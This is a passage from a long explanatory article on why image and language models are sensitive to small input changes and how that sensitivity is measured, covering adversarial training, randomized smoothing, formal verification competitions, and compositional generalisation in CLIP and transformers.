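Ilyas and colleagues did not say that fragile features cause every adversarial error. They cite a researcher who had built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) formally separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Fragile features also appear in medical data, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered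 test images on which fragile features mislead standard networks and robust networks do better.

### Too few examples

A model may also be sensitive because it has had too little data to learn accurate weights. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, and each feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A model trained on a single labelled example can use that example's feature values as its weights, reversing the signs if the example came from the second class. Each weight is then the sum of a signal of size 1 and noise of about 5. On new inputs, the effects of the noise mostly cancel across the features, and the model misclassifies fewer than 1 in 1,000.

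An adversary can choose the direction of each change according to the input's whole weight, including the part due to chance, so changing each input by about 0.25 is enough to flip a typical answer. Averaging 100 examples reduces the part due to chance to about 0.5, and the adversary then has to change each input by nearly 1.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, for data of this kind, one training example can be enough for an error rate of 1% on unchanged inputs. But any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d to withstand a change of fixed size to each of an input's d features.

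Their CIFAR-10 experiment fits the theory. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly, but only 47% of new images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new images correctly, so most of the failure was specific to robustness. Ford and colleagues found a similar gap with random noise. A network trained on noisy images correctly classified 99.9% of those images and 77.5% of new ones with the same amount of noise.

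If a lack of data makes models sensitive to small input changes, more data should help, even if it is unlabelled. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work in which one model automatically labelled extra images, and training on them made small networks more robust.

### Why a one-pixel shift matters

Small changes can cause errors even when nobody has searched for a harmful one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved images by one pixel and counted how often a network's top answer changed. For one version of ResNet50, a standard network, it changed for 14% of images cropped much as in training and 29% of images shrunk and placed on a black background.

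This is consistent with the argument about random signs. A one-pixel shift looks tiny to a person, but it can change a pixel on a sharp edge from black to white, which is a large change in the numbers the network receives.

The network's design is partly responsible. Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image, so when the image shifts, the detectors' responses shift with it. Most of these networks then discard some of the responses to save computation, for example by keeping only every second position. A sharp response at position 4 would be kept, but it would be lost if the object moved and shifted the response to position 5. Engineers call this aliasing, and the standard way to prevent it is to blur a signal before discarding part of it.

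Blurring only partly solves this problem. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added blurring to several networks and improved both their stability and their accuracy on ImageNet. But when Azulay and Weiss tested networks with blurring on small images with black borders, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers.

For example, after blurring and thinning, a single bright point may become (0, 4, 4, 0) or, if it starts one place earlier, (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the total. But if the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

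Azulay and Weiss found that training networks on many slightly shifted crops taught them to ignore small shifts only in images similar to the training images. The top answer hardly ever changed for the most typical images, but it changed almost 30% of the time for the least typical, so stability depends partly on what the development data covers.

A network that discards no positions avoids the problem, but requires too much computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a solution that requires less computation. It chooses which positions to keep based on where the responses are strongest, which makes a network fully stable under whole-pixel shifts even before training. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends this stability to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional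 Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the layers that rescale a network's internal numbers can also cause aliasing.

### Too many features in too little space

The main new explanation of 2025 and 2026 concerns how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if each has its own direction in the space of possible activities and few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so raising one feature slightly changes the apparent strength of others. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising all of those by 0.1 raises its apparent strength by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Small changes to features inside the network therefore add up in the same way as small changes to pixels.

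In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its sensitivity superposition explains. They note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

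*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the best attack on a small linear network from the way the network's features overlap. Attacks found by a search closely matched the formula, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. A close match is expected, because in a linear network the search follows the same gradient that the formula describes.

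Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account with fragile features. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones. However, the set-up made this outcome likely, because a weak feature was never larger than 0.2, while the attacks could change an input by a total distance of roughly 1, enough to easily outweigh any weak feature.

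These explanations are compatible. Fragile features and scarce data concern what a network learns, while superposition concerns how it stores what it has learned.

### When a model is not sensitive enough

Developers can also make a model too insensitive. By definition, a perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. In practice, developers train the model to give the same answer for every change below a chosen size, even though some of those changes may alter what the picture shows.

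In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a network that classifies handwritten digits. It had a mathematical guarantee that it would keep the right answer on at least 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The researchers turned one digit into another while staying within that limit, then asked 40 people to label the results.

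The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images that a program had altered. It agreed with people on only 63% of them, because many now showed a different digit. On 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The guarantee was mathematically correct but overstated the network's accuracy, because it relied on the original labels still being correct.

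An ordinary network agreed with people on only 51% of the program's images that had become a different digit. Five networks built to resist perturbations did worse, agreeing on 8% to 27%. Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse than those trained to withstand smaller ones.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains predictive after changes of 0.4 per pixel. But it is a poor guide to which digit a person would see, so it is another shortcut. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

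A better size limit would not solve the problem for photographs either. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model's answer should change for the pineapple but not for the noise, and no single limit can require both. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance measure that always got this right would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

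### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on clean images, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the main theoretical argument that it can be unavoidable. Suppose one strong input, always 1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak inputs, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak inputs has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But shifting each weak input by 0.06 towards the other class's average makes that answer wrong 99.9% of the time. A model that has to withstand such changes must rely on the strong input, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

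On CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist small input changes are much less accurate on clean images. Ordinary networks reach about 95%. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that its method, using a fairly small network, reaches 82.6% on clean images and 51.0% under strong attacks. Training with larger perturbations lowered an earlier method's clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its accuracy under attack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

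Making a model more robust does not always reduce its accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a digit classifier's error rate on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Zhang's blurring improved both stability and accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists extra unlabelled data among the methods that improve the balance between robustness and accuracy, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method that avoids the usual sharp loss of accuracy.

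The disagreement is about whether fragile features contain information that robust ones lack. The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features can predict the class on their own, but not that a model needs them. If a network with enough data could get the same information from robust features, collecting more data would eventually remove the loss of accuracy. If it could not, as in the example with 10,000 weak inputs, some loss would remain however much data the developers collected. Gorton and Lewis point to another possible drawback of robustness. If superposition is the main cause of sensitivity, a robust network has to store fewer features than a sensitive one of the same size.

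Robustness to one kind of change can also reduce robustness to another. Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks on images with various corruptions, each at five levels of severity. These are their average accuracies:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
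| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both special kinds of training improved the networks' overall average but made them much worse in fog and at low contrast. A team that used either to protect a stop-sign detector against sensor noise would need to retest the detector in fog.

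## How is sensitivity to small changes measured?

Evidence of how well a detector performs under sensor noise or fog ranges from a score on a set of altered images, which is the weakest kind, to a mathematical proof that covers every change up to some size, which is the strongest. Stronger evidence usually takes more computation and applies to a narrower range of changes.

### Testing the same image twice

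In a paired test, developers take the inputs a model gets right, perturb each one and count how many answers change. This matches the condition that Hawkins and colleagues set for a noise failure, which requires the model to have been right without the noise. (Language-model developers do the same with reworded prompts, and roboticists with shifted objects or cameras.)

Comparing accuracy with and without noise can hide some of these failures, because noise sometimes helps by pushing a score from just below the detection threshold to just above it. The detector in the earlier example finds the sign in 950 of 1,000 clean frames and 890 speckled ones, a difference of 60. If it found 15 signs with the speckle that it had missed without it, it must have missed 75 that it had found in the clean frames. The rate of noise failures is then 75/950, or 7.9%, rather than the 60/950, or 6.3%, calculated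 from the difference in accuracy.

If each frame is tested with only one pattern of speckle, a failure rate of 6% could also mean either that the detector fails on the same 6% of frames whatever the pattern, or that it fails on any given frame with about one pattern in 17. The second case is much less dangerous, because each sign appears in many frames as the car approaches. In the first case, the bad frames may all show the same few signs, which the detector would then miss throughout the approach. Repeating the test with 20 patterns per frame would distinguish the two cases.

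### Corruption error and flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned this kind of testing into a standard benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their collection, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

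corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

Here Eₛ is the model's error rate at severity s and Aₛ is AlexNet's. The model's overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions. ResNet50 scored 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet.

Corruption error mixes sensitivity with ordinary accuracy, because it includes images that the model gets wrong even when they are clean. Suppose a model's error rate is 24% on clean images and averages 55% in fog, while AlexNet's is 44% on clean images and 75% in fog. The model's corruption error for fog is 55/75, or 73%, which looks like a clear improvement. But both networks lost 31 percentage points, so the newer one is no less sensitive to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also reported a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term. By that measure, they found almost no progress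 between AlexNet and the ResNets. Even the relative version uses net changes and so misses the images that noise happens to correct. (Whether these corruptions are still unfamiliar to current models is a separate matter.)

For image sequences, Hendrycks and Dietterich counted how often the top answer changes from one frame to the next. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

(number of frames whose answer differs from the previous frame's) / (m(n − 1)).

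If a detector's answer changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, its flip probability on that sequence is 3/30, or 10%. Dividing this by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate. When each frame has fresh random noise, each answer is compared with the answer for the first frame instead of the previous one, because neighbouring frames are then no more alike than distant ones.

Flip counts need no labels, so a team can compute them on any amount of raw video. But a detector that never finds a sign has a perfect flip rate of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

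### How much fog is too much?

A degradation curve plots performance against the strength of a perturbation. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical curve for the stop-sign detector, which plots mean average precision against fog level ε. The curve falls as the fog thickens, and above ε = 0.5 the detector no longer reaches the required mean average precision of 0.90. They argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement if the fog expected in normal operation is below 0.5.

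To use that argument, the team has to relate ε to real fog. In a simple simulation, fog of level ε replaces each pixel value p with (1 − ε)p + εc, where c is the brightness of the fog. Setting ε = 0.5 halves the contrast throughout the picture. On a real road, though, fog hides distant objects more than near ones. An object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β measures the density of the fog, so ε = 1 − e^(−βd). Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β.

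A level of 0.5 therefore corresponds to different weather at different distances. It means a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. If the visibility is 100 metres, the fog level at the sign stays above 0.5 until the car is within 23 metres. The safety requirement applies from 80 metres, so a detector with this curve would not meet it in such fog.

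The team also has to show that the detector performs similarly in simulated and real fog, for instance by recording signs in real fog of known visibility and checking that the scores fall on the curve from the simulated fog. A formula that only reduces contrast leaves out the scattered headlight beams and the drops on the lens that real fog produces.

The crossing point is itself uncertain. Suppose precision falls from 0.92 at ε = 0.45 to 0.88 at ε = 0.55, and the test set is small enough that each precision value could be off by 0.02. The true crossing could then be anywhere between those two values of ε. A curve for fog alone also does not measure performance in fog at night, so Paterson and colleagues test combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, and alter existing images where they cannot get real ones.

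The detector is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. Checking this would require a second curve showing how well people do on the same images. If the human curve also falls steeply at 0.5, it may be sensible to slow the car down, since no detector can find a sign that is no longer visible in the image.

### What can be concluded from 3,000 successes?

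A detector that passes all n independent trials may still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

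One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/3,000, or one in 630. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 100 failures per hour with a sign in view.

The limit is valid only for independent trials drawn from the conditions of interest. With video, a cautious team would again count drives instead of frames, so 3,000 frames from 100 drives would give a limit of 3%. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate. If the detector always fails on one unusual type of sign that appears in 0.02% of frames, it will still pass all 3,000 trials more than half the time.

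The limit also does not apply to perturbations chosen to cause an error. Like the linear model in the previous section, a detector can withstand nearly all random noise and still fail after a much smaller change of this kind.

### Searching for the worst change

Researchers measure a model's resistance to chosen perturbations by attacking it and reporting its accuracy on the altered images. This measure, called robust accuracy, depends on how good the attack is, because a weak attack can miss errors. Many defences that looked strong when their inventors tested them failed once other researchers tried better attacks.

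RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, runs the same group of attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, because the aim is to find the lowest accuracy that any known attack can cause. In its best-known setting, the images come from CIFAR-10 and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

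Progress in this setting has been slow. The best entries reached about 66% in late 2020. CodeSOTA's results page, *Adversarial Robustness*, lists 70.7% and 71.1% for two models from 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports about 74% for a network that classified about 94% of clean images correctly.

A perfect score may be impossible, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed attacked images to people, and estimated that human accuracy levels off at around 90% for this reason. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with digits. Part of the gap between 74% and 100% is therefore due to the altered images rather than the models.

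### Guarantees from random noise

An attack can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness. To show that no harmful change exists within a given distance, researchers need a guarantee, and one way to get it is to build on the random trials described above. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turn an existing network into a new classifier that makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common answer.

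Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ and length have the same meanings as in the previous section. The probability of the runner-up is at most 1 − p_A, and using that value simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

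For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and the network classifies all 3,000 noisy copies of a picture as "stop sign". By the rule of three, p_A is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. If the network classified all of 100,000 copies that way, the radius would grow only to about 1.0.

The simplified formula is the one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, with p_A in place of one minus the error rate. It gives only an estimate for an ordinary network, because it assumes the boundary is flat, but it gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among all networks that give a particular answer on 99.9% of the noisy copies, the share of copies that get that answer falls fastest for a network whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction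 in which the picture changes. Even then, the share stays above one half until the change reaches length σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the most common answer stays the same up to that point.

A radius of 0.77 is small for a large picture. Spread evenly over the six million numbers in a high-definition frame, it is less than a tenth of one brightness level per number. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. A larger σ would give a larger radius for the same p_A, but the network would also have to recognise signs through heavier noise, so p_A tends to fall. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the right answer for 49% of test images under any change shorter than 0.5.

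The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. To have the guarantee while driving, a car would have to run the network 3,000 times on every frame, or 90,000 times a second at 30 frames a second. The confidence level, which Cohen and colleagues set at 99.9%, applies to each picture separately. At 95%, as many as one guarantee in 20 could be wrong.

### Proof by calculation

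In formal verification, a program tries to prove, without random trials, that no change from an allowed set alters the network's answer for a given input. The set might contain every change of at most 2/255 per pixel value. The program may succeed, find a change that does alter the answer (a counterexample) or run out of time.

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It receives two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. Its two internal units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The network subtracts both results from 0.3 to get a score, and a positive score means "stop sign".

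The difference between the pixels must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit lies between 0 and 0.2. If both units were at their maximum, the score would be 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so these bounds do not prove that the answer is safe. But the two units can never be active together, because the second is 0 when x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and the first is 0 when x₂ is larger. The score is therefore always at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the answer is "stop sign" for every allowed change, including those nobody has tested.

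The best verification programs work the same way on a larger scale. They calculate bounds layer by layer, and where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases and calculate again. The number of cases can double with each unit they split, so 1,000 units could in principle need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the problem as NP-complete, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. Their technique speeds up the search by discarding parts of the input range that cannot contain a counterexample.

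### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of these programs compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. Zhou and colleagues belong to the team behind α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists only seven tools in the final ranking.

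*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from July 2026. Thirteen tools took part, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool, vibecheck, was close behind with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

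The winner's 94% does not mean that verification works for 94% of networks in use. Contestants and other researchers propose the problems, and many of the networks are small or have nothing to do with images. A deliberately basic tool, which runs one attack and then one round of bound calculations, settled 46% of the problems. The results on four image benchmarks give a better idea of what α,β-CROWN can do:

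| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Large ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

No tool could prove that any of the road-sign classifiers' answers would stay the same under small changes to the image. The test problems allow changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel. Two of the three classifiers are right on more than 95% of ordinary German signs. However, all 45 problems come from nine images. The classifiers are also unusual because they round their internal numbers to 1 or −1 to save energy, so the result may not apply to other road-sign models.

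The object detector is closer to the one in the stop-sign example. A tool must prove that, under every allowed change, at least one box still has the right label with enough confidence. But the benchmark replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one, and its pictures measure only 52 by 52 pixels. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification methods could not yet handle many of the networks used in industry. The VGG-16 result weakens that claim slightly, since that network has 138 million parameters. However, some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a few pixels, and each tool had about 20 minutes per problem.

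Verification is easier if developers train the network with it in mind. One approach, certified training, lowers a calculated bound on the worst loss as well as the ordinary loss. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way, each on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images | Allowed change per pixel value | Network | Right on clean images | Proof of a right answer | Undecided |
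|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Each network's true robust accuracy lies between the share of images proved robust and that share plus the share left undecided. This range is 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network in the first row and 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may well be more robust even though it has fewer proofs.

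Developers who want proofs of robustness have to accept lower accuracy. At 8/255, the better certified network is provably robust on 35.5% of images and classifies only 57.2% of clean images correctly. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues withstands attack on about 74% of images and classifies about 94% of clean ones correctly, but the 74% is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. A team choosing between the two must decide whether it prefers a low robustness figure that is proven or a much higher one that is probably about right.

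### Can the proofs be wrong?

Verification programs have bugs, so a claimed proof can be false. The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designers know the right answer in advance. On a benchmark of 200 problems about image transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. The designers had already removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and no contestant found one for the remaining images, so a program that answered "robust" every time would have received the same perfect score. ACT may have made a real advance, but elsewhere in the competition it gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

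Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after nearly every step. For an input very close to a decision boundary, the running network can therefore give a different answer from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues note that the answer in such cases can even depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

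### From pixels to fog

Paterson and colleagues make the more basic objection that proofs about small changes to individual pixels are mathematically convenient but can "lose semantic meaning", which is crucial for safety. A driver wants to know how the model handles rain and fog, and a limit on the change per pixel doesn't describe those conditions.

In the fog formula, white fog of level ε changes a black pixel from 0 to ε, so a proof for changes of up to 8/255 covers such fog only up to ε = 0.03, which is barely visible. Allowing larger changes does not help. A limit of 0.5 per pixel value is wide enough to include moderate fog, but changes within that limit could also turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, where no detector should still report a stop sign.

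The remedy is to restrict the proof to changes that fog can cause. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a method that puts a mathematical model of a perturbation such as fog, blur or reduced contrast in front of the network and verifies the two together. The input picture is fixed and only the perturbation level ε varies, so the program has to consider a single number between 0 and some limit instead of millions of pixel changes that can combine in any way. If the proof succeeds, the classifier gives the right answer for that picture at every fog level up to the limit, including levels between the points a team would test for a degradation curve.

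Such a proof applies only to the pictures in the verification set and to fog that behaves like the model. The team also has to relate ε to visibility on the road, as it would for a curve. Paterson and colleagues therefore require two justifications with any proof: that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the formal model represents the real network and its surroundings well enough.

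Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition use these more meaningful changes. In one, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tools must show that a classifier identifies all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, though the proofs cover only the slants that the second network can generate. The other benchmark uses slight movements of a robot's camera indoors. The best tools proved 93 of 100 answers safe and found counterexamples to six, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

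## Do large general-purpose models still have these weaknesses?

Large general-purpose models still have both weaknesses. Most of the models described so far had one job, such as finding stop signs or diagnosing pneumonia. General-purpose models are trained on much broader data, often hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or a large part of the text on the web, and people use them for tasks that nobody specified in advance. More varied data and written-out intermediate steps substantially reduce coverage failures. The evidence on sensitivity is more mixed, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure it.

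### Rare concepts

CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP picks the caption that fits best. It can therefore sort pictures into classes that nobody trained it to recognise. Researchers called this ability "zero-shot" because they assumed the classes were new to the model.

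Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, checked that assumption. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections and counted how many training pictures showed each one. A picture counted only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the results of ten CLIP models, whose training collections ranged from 3 million to 400 million pictures. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

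accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of training pictures).

Suppose a model's accuracy on a concept rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training pictures of that concept. If the model is right 30% of the time with 100 pictures, it would need 1,000 to reach 40% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The scores of 24 text-to-image models followed the same pattern.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the trend arose because common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a collection of 200 million and trained on the rest, and frequency still predicted accuracy. But rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise. A particular variant of an airliner, for example, is both rarer on the web than a dog and harder to recognise. The straight lines also come from averages over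 groups of concepts with similar counts, so a single concept may lie far from the line.

Most concepts were rare, and largely the same ones were rare in every web collection studied. Pooling several collections would therefore mostly add pictures of things that were already common. Every model, including those trained on two billion pictures, did markedly worse on Let It Wag!, a new test built from rare concepts.

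The grids described earlier count a cell as covered once it contains one example. CLIP had no such threshold, because each tenfold increase in examples improved its performance by about the same amount.

Later work is more encouraging about new combinations of objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pictures of objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could predict its performance from how often each object had occurred separately. Such a model still has trouble with rare objects, but much less with new pairings of common ones.

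### Familiar operations in a new order

For a language model, the combination missing from the training data may be a sequence of steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) examines whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out known operations in an order they have not seen. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions.

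The researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to six-letter strings. One operation sorts the letters alphabetically, one keeps only the vowels, and one replaces every letter with the next in the alphabet, with z becoming a. "Direct" models learnt only from the final result, while "step-by-step" models also learnt to write down the result of each operation. The models scored 90% to 100% on new strings when they had trained on the same sequence of operations, so testing on ordinary held-back data would have revealed no problem.

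With these operations, direct models often did well on unseen sequences too, reaching 70% to 100% in some settings. When the operations were random lookup tables instead, each swapping every letter for another, direct models scored zero on unseen sequences, even those with only two operations. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect in both cases, provided the test sequences were the same length as the training ones.

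The direct models had succeeded because different sequences of operations can have the same effect. Sorting "cab" and then shifting it gives "bcd", and so does shifting it and then sorting it. The order matters only if the string contains a z and at least one other letter, so the two sequences agree on about 79% of random six-letter strings. A model that has learnt one sequence can therefore score about 79% on the other without being able to combine operations. This doesn't work with random lookup tables, because changing their order almost always changes the result.

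To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences whose results matched on more than a chosen share of 1,000 random strings. They then varied how many of the test sequences belonged to a group that also occurred in training. These are the direct models' scores on sequences of six operations:

| Share of matching results needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no test groups seen in training | Accuracy, all test groups seen in training |
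|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

In the first row, even a weak resemblance to a training sequence stops a test sequence from counting as new, and the models fail almost completely when no training sequence has the same effect as the test sequence. In the last row, a test sequence can agree with a training sequence on 90% of strings and still count as new, and the models appear to generalise very well. A team that tests a model on "unseen combinations" could get either result, depending on how it defines "unseen".

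Coverage also mattered in a more familiar way. Some operations appeared in certain positions more often in testing than in training, and the researchers measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of test sequences that have operation i in a given position, and qᵢ is the share in training. They averaged D over all positions. With two operations that are equally common in testing, D is 0 if they are also equally common in training, 0.51 if the training split is 90 to 10, and 1.61 if it is 99 to 1. It becomes infinite if one of them never occurs in that position in training. As D rose, the accuracy of direct and step-by-step models alike fell steadily. Step-by-step models also did well only on sequences about as long as those in training. Writing out the steps turns an unfamiliar sequence into a series of familiar operations,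 but the model still has to have seen each operation in a similar place.

These were tiny models on artificial tasks. Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems with several programs for each problem. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same problem, and only minimally when it did not. The pattern held when they replaced the functions' names with random strings, so the model was not simply recognising names. However, they did not control for how similar the programs were, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

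### Which robot tasks need demonstrations?

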